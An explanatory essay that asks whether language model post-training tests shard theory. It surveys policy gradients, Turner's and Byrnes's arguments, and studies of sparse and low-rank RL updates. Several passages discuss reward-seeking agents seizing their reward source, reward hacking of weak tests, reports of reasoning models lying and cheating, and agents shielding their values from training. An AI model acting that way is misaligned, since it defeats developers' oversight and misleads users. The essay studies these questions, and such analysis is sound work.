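# Is language model post-training a fair test of shard theory?

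## What does shard theory say, and about what kind of learner?

Shard theory is an account of how a learner that receives rewards develops values. According to the theory, reward builds up many separate influences on the learner's decisions, rather than a single goal, and each influence is active only in certain circumstances. What people call a value is, on this account, a group of such influences. *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), developed the idea largely through human examples and applied it to artificial agents.

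*Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) described the project as a search for systematic relationships between the rewards a learner gets and the values it ends up with. If such relationships exist, developers could choose rewards that produce the values they want in an AI system. Udell also thought the attempt was "probably not going to pan out", and Pope and Turner presented much of their detail as speculation. Alignment researcher Lawrence Chan later condensed the theory into nine theses.

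The examples in these essays are mostly babies, adults eating pizza, and robots that tidy up or collect things. Language models now go through a lot of reinforcement learning, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence. How much that evidence bears on shard theory depends on what their training does and on the kind of learner Pope and Turner had in mind.

### How developers train a language model

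Training begins with pretraining. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Nobody rewards the network for being helpful at this stage, but it picks up a lot of knowledge about grammar, facts and the ways people behave, because good prediction requires it. The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, says that a base model "does not answer you". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), this is because a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If a user asks for a recipe, it may well continue with a second request for a recipe, as on a forum page.

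Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions and good answers, then train the model to imitate the answers. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, with no reward or trial and error. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes fine-tuning from putting a few examples in the prompt on the grounds that fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

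Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements instead of examples. People compare the model's answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the scores come from a model, flattery or padding can earn a high score. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute, trains on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model or a reinforcement loop. The difference matters for shard theory, which is about the effects of reward, because a model that has only been through direct preference optimization has never received a reward for something it had just done.

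Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks the outcome of each attempt, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. Flattery has no effect on such a check, but the check can still measure the wrong thing. If the tests cover three cases, code that handles only those three gets full reward, and training makes such code more likely.

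### The policy gradient update

Both kinds of reinforcement commonly rely on policy gradient methods. The algorithm that *Large Language Models* describes for RLHF, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is one of them. Write π for the learner's policy, meaning the probabilities it gives to its possible actions, and θ for its weights. The learner is in situation s, takes action a and receives a reward. In the simplest version its weights then change by

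Δθ = α · A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The last factor, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more probable in that situation. The advantage, A, is how much better the outcome was than the learner could expect from that situation. The step size, α, is a small constant. A positive advantage moves the weights towards repeating the action, a negative one moves them away from it, and an outcome exactly as good as expected leaves them unchanged.

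OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a teaching page on these methods, also proves that an action should get no credit for rewards that came before it. An earlier reward is already fixed when the learner acts, so it factors out of the average. That leaves the average of ∇ log π over the actions the learner might take, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one and any changes in them cancel out. Practitioners use the same identity to subtract an expected value from the reward, which gives the advantage without biasing the update.

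With a language model, one can treat the whole answer as a single action or each token as a separate action. The technical note *llm rl variance* writes out both versions. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so if the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, every token gets the same multiplier and the two versions are equivalent. Rewarding a correct proof that contains a pointless digression therefore reinforces the digression as well.

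For shard theory the important point is what the update cannot do. An action that the learner never tries earns no reward, however well it would have paid. Something similar holds inside the network. The gradient reaches each weight by way of the units that were active when the learner chose, and a weight leading out of a unit whose output was zero changes by exactly zero. A computation that lay dormant gets no credit for the reward. (An update can still alter it by accident, if it shares weights with computations that did run.)

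Suppose a learner decides whether to grab by adding up the evidence from three detectors. The juice detector is on and has weight 2, the blue-wall detector is on and has weight 0, and the dog detector is off. Under the usual logistic formula, the probability of grabbing is about 0.88. The learner grabs, and the advantage is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the juice weight grows by 0.5 × (1 − 0.88), or about 0.06. The blue-wall weight grows by the same amount, although the wall did not affect the decision, and the dog weight does not change.

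So any part that was active gets credit here, whether or not it was responsible for the choice. Turner ran into this problem with the first version of *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which held that reward reinforces the computations that precede it. That November Turner withdrew this as a general truth about policy gradients, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Over many rewards, credit tends to go more to the parts that were responsible. Juice is present every time a grab is rewarded, while the colour of the wall varies, and a grab at a blue wall with no juice in front of it turns out worse than expected.

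### The baby and the juice

The central example in Pope and colleagues is a baby who comes to value juice. It rests on three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the sheet of tissue that does much of the brain's learning, starts out locally random. Genes set its large-scale layout but not its fine wiring, so a newborn has no circuit for juice or friendship. The second is that the brain learns by self-supervised prediction, constantly guessing what it is about to sense and correcting itself against what it then senses. The third is that the brain also learns by reinforcement. When inborn circuits fire in response to simple signals such as sugar on the tongue, the thoughts and movements that led up to that moment become more likely to recur in similar circumstances.

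The baby still isn't a blank slate, as Pope told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). Genes supply reflexes, probably a tendency to look at faces, and above all the circuits that determine what is rewarding. Pope's starting guess was that genes and environment each account for about half of any behavioural trait. Shard theory's claim is about how genes act. They might make sugar more rewarding for one child than for another, and experience then builds the circuitry that leads the first child to seek out ice cream.

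Pope also described a case that the three assumptions alone do not explain. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the mouths of rats, which learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although nothing in their history of rewards had favoured it. Pope proposed that rats have a further inborn mechanism, which learns to predict the taste of salt and can make whatever predicts that taste attractive when the body is short of salt.

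In the juice story, a hungry baby is waving her arms near a pouch of apple juice and happens to get some in her mouth. The sugar activates her reward circuit, which slightly strengthens the link between what she just saw, a pouch in the middle of her view, and the grabbing movement she just made. After enough of these episodes, she grabs a pouch in front of her almost by reflex. If the pouch is behind her, she does nothing about it, because her brain does not yet represent pouches she cannot see.

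Meanwhile her brain is getting better at predicting what comes next, which requires keeping track of things that are out of sight. She acquires an early world model, so her brain can now register "juice behind me" as a state. One day she turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens the link between that state and turning. Juice has begun to influence her even when she can't see it, although the reward circuit still responds only to sugar.

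Later, the child can plan by considering several courses of action, predicting where each one leads, and acting on one of them. When her world model predicts that a plan, such as walking to the kitchen, will lead to juice, the circuits that earlier rewards built make her more likely to carry it out. Pope and Turner's metaphor for this influence on probabilities is "bidding". Other circuits may make other plans more likely at the same moment.

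Together these influences make up the juice shard. A shard is a set of computations that influence decisions in certain contexts and were strengthened by similar reinforcement in the past. The grab, the turn and the trip to the kitchen belong to one shard because sugar reward after drinking juice strengthened all of them.

The shard steers the baby toward juice rather than reward. Whenever the reward came, her brain was representing pouches, kitchens and the taste of apple. It had no concept of a reward circuit, so the reward could not strengthen any thoughts about reward. She may learn years later that she has such a circuit, but by then she already makes plans to get juice. The shard would not favour a plan to stimulate the circuit with an electrode, because that plan would not lead to juice.

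Udell tells much the same story about a lollipop and adds a guess at the mechanism. The inborn circuitry might strengthen everything that ran in the last thirty seconds, except what was already running just before. Such a crude rule would credit many things, including random twitches. The twitches don't reliably lead to more sugar, so they never develop further, while anything that helps even a little becomes established. The young learner ends up with a broad collection of stand-ins for the reward.

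Udell thinks an adult's shards can work against one another. A student who dislikes her own egoistic streak turns down the most prestigious law school because she expects it to make that streak worse. Most people avoid heroin although they know how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry. Udell says the heroin case would be inexplicable if people sought reinforcement. That goes too far, since a patient seeker of reward could also refuse heroin because of the miserable years that tend to follow. Udell is more careful about a weakness in the theory. People get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new penalty, and a crude inborn rule gives no reason to expect that improvement.

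### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Turner's essay generalises the point about juice. Turner claims that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that are mainly reward optimizers, meaning agents that reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In the essay's example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward for eating pizza, without the pizza, over a pizza that brings no reward. Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, and many people had concluded that a very capable agent would want the reward itself and might seize control of its source. Turner also holds that reward is a signal that changes the agent, not an expression of how good an outcome is.

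Shard theory holds that a reward update strengthens the computations that were active when the reward arrived. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins at those moments, so the update strengthens that processing. Later the robot may learn, correctly, that the button alters its network. That knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never reinforced any computation about pressing it. A robot whose plans aim at tidy rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would gradually produce a robot that presses buttons instead of tidying.

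Turner gives little weight to two familiar objections. Some theorems show that certain algorithms must end up with the policy that collects the most reward, but their conditions include trying everything, even fatal accidents and hard drugs, and no agent in the real world explores like that. Training also selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies high reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, an agent that heads for red things scores as well as one that cares about reward. Turner does expect agents to develop some weaker, secondary interest in reward, and describes the whole model as weakly held.

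Critics argued that training should, over time, favour a learner that seeks reward. A learner with a good understanding of the world can choose the actions that it expects to earn reward. It will earn as much reward as a learner that just tries to do the task, and more wherever reward and task differ, for instance because the reward function contains a mistake. The strength of this objection depends on how often reward and task differ during training, and on whether the learner ever tries the actions that exploit the difference. Both depend on the particular training set-up and cannot be inferred from the word "reward" alone.

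In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting". A model-free algorithm adjusts the policy directly from the rewards it receives. A model-based algorithm can search a model of the environment for actions with high predicted reward, which makes the essay's claim harder to defend in that setting.

The restriction protects the claim only partly, because it applies to the algorithm that changes the weights, and the resulting network can contain a different kind of algorithm. For example, a simple network trained by policy gradient learns to pull the left of two levers when only that one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until many further updates have undone the habit. A network with memory can be given a record of its recent pulls and rewards and trained through many such switches, also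 by a model-free rule. It will then change levers after a few failures, even with its weights frozen.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang et al., 2016) demonstrated the effect on a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish habit from planning. The learner chooses left or right. Each option usually leads to a different state but occasionally leads to the other option's usual state, and the two states differ in how often they give a reward. Suppose the learner chooses left, reaches the state that left rarely leads to, and gets a reward. A habitual learner would choose left again, while a planner would choose right, because right usually leads to that state. Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network, which has memory, and it behaved like the planner.

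This is good evidence that a model-free training rule cannot, by itself, rule out a reward optimizer, but not that such training usually produces one. The two-step task consists only of collecting reward, so the experiment could not offer the network the choice by which Turner defines a reward optimizer. The network also received its past rewards as input, so it had a reward signal to follow. A weaker version of Turner's claim still holds. The pursuit of reward does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, and it needs a particular cause where it appears. One possible cause is that the learner already has the concept of reward when it receives its first reward.

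### A learner that starts nearly blank

Unlike such a learner, the baby has no concepts in her cortex when her first rewards arrive. Her concepts and attachments then develop together, and she learns the concept of reward last, after her attachments have formed. Much of the case for a shard that steers her toward juice, and not toward reward itself, depends on this order.

A language model learns about the same things in a different order. Before its first reward, it has been trained on text about juice and parents, about addiction, and about reinforcement learning itself, and it can continue a text in the voice of someone who values almost anything. Turner wrote in 2022 that pretraining alters the starting point "in a way which I have not yet tried to analyze", and conceded in 2025 that this difference mattered more than the essay had allowed. Udell expected the theory to offer some insight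 into language models too, but with less confidence. One later story in the series, about a robot that comes to value diamonds, does start with a pretrained learner. Reward still forms the value in that story, by tying the robot's movements to a concept of diamond that it has already learned through prediction.

Pope, talking to Filan, was more struck by the similarity between brains and language models. In Pope's view, most of the cognition in both comes from prediction, and a little reinforcement steers it. Pope's reservation was that a brain receives reward throughout its life, and reward that switched on only after childhood "would be absurd for a biological organism". Language models receive reward in roughly that way, since it starts in post-training. Reward can strengthen only computations that already run, and a baby has almost none at first, so whatever values she later has must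 have grown under reward. A language model can have many such computations before any reward arrives, so a value that shows up after post-training may already have been there.

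## How does a language model's training differ from that learner's?

A language model already knows a great deal when it receives its first reward, while the baby is nearly blank. This contrast combines three separate differences. First, the model has its concepts before any reward, while the baby's concepts and attachments develop together. Second, pretraining gives the model behaviour as well as knowledge. Third, the model's outputs during pretraining don't affect the text it learns from next, whereas the baby's movements determine much of what she sees next. A learner could differ from the baby in only one of these ways, and each difference affects a different part of the theory.

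### Concepts, behaviour and data

When the baby first tastes juice, the reward can strengthen little more than a link between a sight and a movement. A language model working on a programming exercise may be representing the program, its purpose, the tests, and the fact that developers reward models for passing tests, and the reward could strengthen the influence of any of these. Shard theory describes the effect of reward in the same way for both, but it predicts the resulting values much less definitely for the language model because the reward has so many concepts to act on.

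The difference in behaviour is easiest to see in the mathematics. Suppose the training text continues a context c with the token x. In the simplest version of pretraining, the weights then change by

Δθ = α · ∇θ log πθ(x | c)

The pretraining update is the policy gradient update with the advantage fixed at 1 and somebody else's token in place of the learner's own action. The same network predicts and writes, so training it to expect a token also makes it more likely to produce that token. Reinforcement can only reward what a learner has already tried, but pretraining can teach a model to write an apology before it has ever written one. The baby differs because expecting juice behind her did not reliably make her turn until a reward had linked the two.

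Her movements also affect what she learns. A baby who likes juice looks at juice pouches more, gets better at predicting them and drinks more juice, so an early preference can strengthen itself. This can't happen in pretraining, because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't change what it sees next. It also can't happen in supervised fine-tuning on answers that other people wrote. It can happen in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for its own answers, so a preference can influence which behavior gets reinforced.

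### The argument Turner gave up

In December 2025 Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, revisited the 2022 essay on reward and admitted missing that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins. This invalidated one of the essay's arguments, which extended the point about the baby to trained systems in general. According to that argument, a system has no reward-seeking thoughts to strengthen early in training, and by the time it acquires some, other goals already control its behavior.

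The argument fails for a language model, which can represent reward from the start of reinforcement learning, though it may still hold for the baby. This difference also weakens a reply in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner considers why a young agent would not put trash away for the sake of the reward, and responds by asking why it would not do so for the sake of a blue wall in the room. The two ideas are equally far-fetched for a robot with no concept of reward, but not for a model that has learned from the web, which contains many stories about AI systems that pursue reward and hardly any about AI systems that pursue blue walls.

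Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because the model already has the concept of reward, which training can reinforce. A base model may also have absorbed from its pretraining text the stereotype that clever AIs always want reward, and may act it out once it classifies itself as a clever AI. This would require no reward at all. Finally, language models are easier to direct than Turner expected. A developer who wanted a reward optimizer could perhaps get one by asking, or by telling a model to do its tasks for the sake of reward and then training it on the results.

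Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unprompted. To be a counterexample, a model would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Turner makes a separate prediction about the cause. To show that reinforcement, rather than the stereotype, caused the behaviour, researchers would need further evidence, such as the same behaviour in a model whose pretraining text never mentioned AI. They would not need that control for the baby, who has read nothing about how she is supposed to behave.

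### A robot that learns to value diamonds

Turner blames the oversight on a habit of thinking about robots. The clearest example is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 story on the TurnTrout site about how developers might train an AI to make a lot of diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are simpler. Turner did not mean the story as a forecast. It uses reinforcement learning because that was more comfortable to reason about, although language modelling already looked like a more probable route to general AI.

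In the story, a large network is first pretrained to predict several kinds of data. It then learns to control a body by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After this, the robot gets a positive reward for going near a diamond and a negative one for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. The network already has a concept of diamond, which separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones, so a fairly simple change to the weights can connect "diamond ahead" with moving forward.

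The robot then trains on chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Because a diamond is present at every reward, the diamond shard grows more than any other. Eventually the robot understands its own training well enough to protect that shard. It does so because a robot that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them.

Before its first reward, this robot already has concepts and even some tendency to walk towards diamonds, which it picked up from the people it imitated. But Turner assumes that it does not yet know about its training when the diamond shard forms. If it did, it might care about something else and approach diamonds only to collect the reward and keep its real values from changing. A robot that had learned mainly from video and movement might well not know about its training, but a language model does. A network that had learned enough about the world to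 have a reliable concept of diamonds probably would too, unless its developers had removed the relevant data, a possibility that Turner mentions in passing.

Because the robot has a body, a trainer can also put a diamond in front of it, then a sapphire, and see fairly clearly what the reward has taught it to value. A language model is rewarded for a piece of text, and a correct answer, a satisfied user and a high score usually occur together. The trainer therefore needs a more ingenious test to tell which of them the model has learned to value.

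| | Baby with juice | Diamond robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts at the first reward | Almost none | Many, but not of its own training | Many, including reward and training |
| Behaviour at the first reward | Reflexes and random movements | Movements learned from people | Much of what people do in writing |
| Influence of its actions on the data it learns to predict | From the start | Once rewards begin | None in pretraining |

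Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had posed a stricter form of the diamond problem, criticised the story in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Soares doubted that rewards for reaching diamonds would ever make the robot intelligent, and argued that if the trainers added tasks that require thought, the rewards would also promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that the robot already has skills from prediction and imitation, and that reinforcement can rearrange and reweight them. Turner drew a comparison with human experts, who are often good at knowing which facts about a patient matter but bad at weighing them, so a simple formula that uses the same facts can do better.

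That answer is reasonable, but it makes the story less distinctive. If the skills and some of the walking towards diamonds come from imitation, then much of reward's effect is to select among existing behaviours, even in a story by one of the theory's founders. Soares's objection also has little force against language models, because imitation has already taught them to solve many problems before their first reward.

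Other objections from Soares apply to both learners. For example, rewards for diamonds might produce an attachment to glitter, or to being near diamonds rather than to diamonds existing. Turner agreed that the right shard might not form, but expected most unintended attachments to form alongside it, and thought that training with other objects, such as sapphires, would help.

Soares also argued that the strongest value need not survive reflection. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only a faint unease about it, yet on reflection stop because of the unease. Turner answered that an agent that decides mainly by how many diamonds will result has no reason to turn itself into one that makes fewer. His argument holds only if the diamond shard is in control when the agent starts to reflect. One commenter expected the shards most closely tied to planning, such as a taste for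 power or for doing science, to have the advantage.

### Imitation without wanting to imitate

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies what AI with brain-like algorithms would be like, puts most weight on the difference in behaviour. Random outputs almost never add up to a skilful plan, so Byrnes (2025) asks in *Foom & Doom 2* why an AI produces each step of one. For current language models, Byrnes thinks the answer is nearly always that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. Pretraining turns an observation, for example that the next letter is "a", directly into the behaviour of writing "a".

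According to Byrnes, brains cannot turn predictions directly into actions, because the two come in different forms. Predicting what a friend is about to say means predicting sounds, while saying it oneself means sending commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. Byrnes holds that people, unlike base models, imitate each other because they want to, and that this desire traces back to reward. For example, people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

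Byrnes uses this to explain why language models are mostly friendly. People who write kindly are not usually plotting a betrayal, so a model that imitates them acquires mostly lasting kindness. An agent that gets its behaviour from reward alone doesn't acquire kindness by imitation. If it sees a man queuing for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and it will queue if it already wants some, but the man's good manners give it no reason to be polite. Most people feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to inborn social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. On this view, the friendliness of today's models is evidence about those models, but very weak evidence about future agents whose behaviour comes from reinforcement.

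Post-training has a modest role in Byrnes's account. Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would end in betrayal given the chance, and everything else, such as bad temper and incoherence. RLHF removes most of the last group. But the two sorts of kindness look the same to the people who rate the answers, so RLHF leaves the ratio between them roughly as it was after pretraining. RLVR rewards success however it is achieved, and Byrnes suspects that it shifts the ratio towards betrayal. The evidence for that shift is thin. It is a general argument about agents that pursue results, plus reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors did.

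In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends the argument to superintelligent AI. Byrnes argues that only imitation and consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their expected results, can explain competence. On this view, imitation cannot make a system much more capable than the people it imitates. Either language models remain imitators and a different kind of AI overtakes them, or developers modify them until consequentialism predominates. In both cases, the protection that came from imitating decent people is lost.

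In a comment on the essay, Byrnes describes a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. To invent new sciences there, he argues, they would have to keep changing their weights, and something would have to decide which ideas to keep. This would gradually dilute the influence of pretraining. Another commenter replied that developers could keep training the models' character throughout, and that models might interpret new experience through the values they already had, much as people do. Neither has experimental evidence for their view.

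Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that an agent of this future kind would get its values from reward, but they disagree about what those values would be. Byrnes expects the agent to pursue an objective ruthlessly unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, while shard theory predicts a collection of particular attachments, like the baby's. They disagree partly because they consider different algorithms. Byrnes has in mind agents that use a model of the world to evaluate plans, while Turner restricted the 2022 essay to model-free policy gradients. If Byrnes is right about imitation, a friendly language model cannot settle the disagreement, because its friendliness may have little to do with reward.

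### Counting the bits

Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of why a language model does something competent, and supports the figure with an example that *Foom & Doom 2* calls "somewhat-made-up". A user asks for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability is 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. One can express each stage's contribution in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

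bits = log₂(probability after ÷ probability before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Multiplied by | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% | 10⁴⁷ | 156.1 |
| RLHF | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 1% to 30% | 30 | 4.9 |

Pretraining contributes 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%. For that share to reach 99% with the same gains from post-training, the random network would have to start at about 10⁻²⁴⁸.

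That discrepancy matters less than what the bits measure, which is mostly the ability to put words in a sensible order. If a network picks at random from 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular string of just eleven tokens is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Real proofs run to hundreds of tokens, so the true starting probability would be far lower, even allowing for the many ways to write a correct proof, and pretraining's share would be well above 99%. The percentage depends heavily on the length of the answer.

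A change in values, on the other hand, can take very few bits. Suppose a base model tells users an unwelcome truth half the time, and post-training raises that to 99%. Post-training has then contributed slightly less than one bit, although most people would say the model now has a different character. Byrnes's example is a good argument that capabilities come mainly from pretraining. Byrnes also thinks that human-like desires come with those capabilities, but we can't establish that by counting bits.

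The example does show why reinforcement needs a good starting point. With a success rate of 10⁻⁵⁰, no learner would ever produce a correct proof for the reward to strengthen. At 0.1%, a learner would produce one about every thousand attempts. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that imitation supplies information with every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach something new. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. When only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it carries about a hundredth of a bit on average.

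### Is the language model really so foreign?

Shard theory assumes that the brain learns by prediction as well as from reward, so a long period of predictive training does not in itself exclude language models as a test of the theory. But this argument covers only the knowledge a model gains from pretraining, and pretraining also gives it behaviour.

Adults are a closer match to a base model because they already have a full set of concepts, including pleasure and addiction. Someone who becomes a parent at thirty-five or takes up sailing at fifty still comes to care about the child or the boat, so a learner can apparently form new attachments to things in the world long after it has learned what reward is. But adults also have settled values, which count against any plan to live for pleasure alone. It is less clear that a base model has settled values, since it can write in the voice of almost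 anyone.

Adults also care somewhat about reward. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. That choice comes close to meeting the essay's own test for a reward optimizer, though Turner adds that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are probably different.

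Byrnes's picture also fits older language models better than recent ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2025) described RLVR as the major new stage of training in 2025, and said that it leads models to develop problem-solving strategies that look to people like reasoning. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued on similar grounds that Byrnes should be less certain that capabilities come mostly from pretraining. Byrnes had already allowed that the rule might stop holding if RLVR grew enough, and said that people should then worry more about deception.

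More reinforcement makes language models more relevant to shard theory, because more of their behaviour will have developed under reward and in response to their own actions. Their concepts still came first, however. How much more relevant the models have become depends on how much reinforcement developers now use and how much it alters the weights.

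## Is post-training really brief and low-rank?

Post-training can be very small by one measure and very large by another, even for the same model. Commentators often combine separate measures when they describe it as a brief, low-rank adjustment to a model that pretraining has already made. If they are right, reward has had little opportunity to build shards in language models, and post-training is a poor place to look for evidence about shard theory.

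There are at least five ways to measure how much post-training changes a model: the number of weights that differ afterwards, the rank of the difference, the amount of information in the training signal, the compute used, and the effect on behaviour. Only the effect on behaviour comes close to measuring values, and it is the hardest to quantify.

### Sparse updates and low-rank updates

Most of a language model's weights are entries in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A typical matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. Training turns such a matrix W into W + ΔW, where the update ΔW is a matrix of the same size.

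A sparse update leaves most entries of a weight matrix unchanged. If training changes 5% of the entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it changes about 839,000 numbers. A low-rank update may change every entry, but its pattern is regular enough that far fewer numbers can describe it. In a rank-one update, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the whole update can be described by 4,096 numbers for that row and 4,096 multipliers, or 8,192 in total.

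An update can be sparse or low-rank without being both. Changing only the 4,096 entries on the diagonal leaves 99.98% of the matrix unchanged, but the update has full rank because no row is a linear combination of the others. The 839,000 scattered changes can also have full rank.

The mathematics of a rank-one update is closer to shard theory than one might expect. Call the shared row v and the column of multipliers d. When the layer receives an input x, its output becomes

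(W + d vᵀ) x = W x + (v · x) d

The product v · x is large when the input strongly matches the pattern v and zero when it doesn't match at all, so the update adds the push d only in contexts where v is present. Shard theory says values consist of context-dependent influences, and this is a very simple one, so a low rank is no evidence against shards. Llama 3.1 8B, which is used in several of these experiments, has 224 such matrices in its layers, and a rank-one update to each could add 224 such influences.

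The policy gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token. Each is the outer product of d and v, where v is the layer's input when the model produced the token, and d is the change in the layer's output that would have made the token more probable, scaled by the advantage. Training adds up these matrices over millions of tokens. Because the contexts vary, the total can easily reach full rank even if the model has learned only one value.

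### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public copies of ten models from before and after post-training with seven algorithms. In their summary, this training changed between 5% and 30% of the weights. The changes were spread almost evenly across the layers, and in the four models they checked for rank, the updates averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Supervised fine-tuning changed at least 85% of the weights.

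Four of the seven algorithms, including direct preference optimization, train the model on a fixed set of answers. The sparsest updates, which changed only 4% or 5% of the weights, came from this group. Training changed between 14% and 31.5% of the weights in the models that learned from their own attempts.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the data. A model needs to change less when it learns from text similar to what it would have written. They found sparse updates even after supervised fine-tuning, when the model was trained on a selection of its own best answers. A sparse update is therefore not a reliable sign that reward was involved.

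Rounding is also part of the explanation. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight by 0.00003, the stored number stays the same.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ignored any difference below 0.00001, which is 2% of a weight of 0.0005. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test that adjusts to the size of each weight, and found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged. The choice of test greatly affects the result. For DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, *The Path Not Taken* reports that 54% of weights stayed the same, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the older cut-off, reports 77%.

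When Zhu and colleagues increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite an experiment in which storing the weights more precisely had the same effect without improving the model's performance. Reinforcement evidently changes many weights by amounts too small to show up in the stored file.

However, rounding does not explain why the visible changes recur in the same places. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that had started from the same weights and then gone through reinforcement learning on different data. In one middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in at least one model of a pair changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they rotated a pretrained model's matrices without changing its outputs, the overlap disappeared. The arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore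 helps determine where the visible changes occur, and a model trained from scratch starts without any such arrangement.

Wu and colleagues found that updates became steadily less sparse as reinforcement learning with PPO went on, in two models with about one billion and four billion weights. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their two least sparse reinforcement learning updates come from a long project that trained a model on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. A figure from a short run on mathematics alone therefore probably understates how many weights change in a commercial model.

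Wu and colleagues also compared pairs of models that had learned similar tasks in separate reinforcement learning runs, and found that the two models' updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. Two arbitrary directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so this result is less striking than it sounds. It is also compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change the same weights by unrelated amounts.

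Better evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who averaged the weights of two models. The merged model performed better than the average of its parents when both had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, but worse when both had been trained with reinforcement learning. Separate reinforcement learning runs seem to find solutions that don't combine well. They tested only mathematics and code, so we don't know whether the models' values also differed.

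### Why a rank of one can be enough

If the updates have nearly full rank, it may seem odd that so many people call them low-rank. The idea owes a lot to a popular training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + γBA

The constant γ scales the update. At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the update is the d vᵀ from the earlier example. Developers like the method because it saves memory and lets one copy of a large model serve many customers, each with their own small adapter.

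Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares adapters of various ranks with full training, in which every weight can change. When the researchers rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for correct answers to math problems, a rank-one adapter did as well as full training. In a larger experiment with a Qwen model, adapters and full training had almost identical learning curves, and both produced models that checked their own work and backtracked from mistakes. The adapters needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and they did worse when the researchers applied them only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset was too large for them to absorb.

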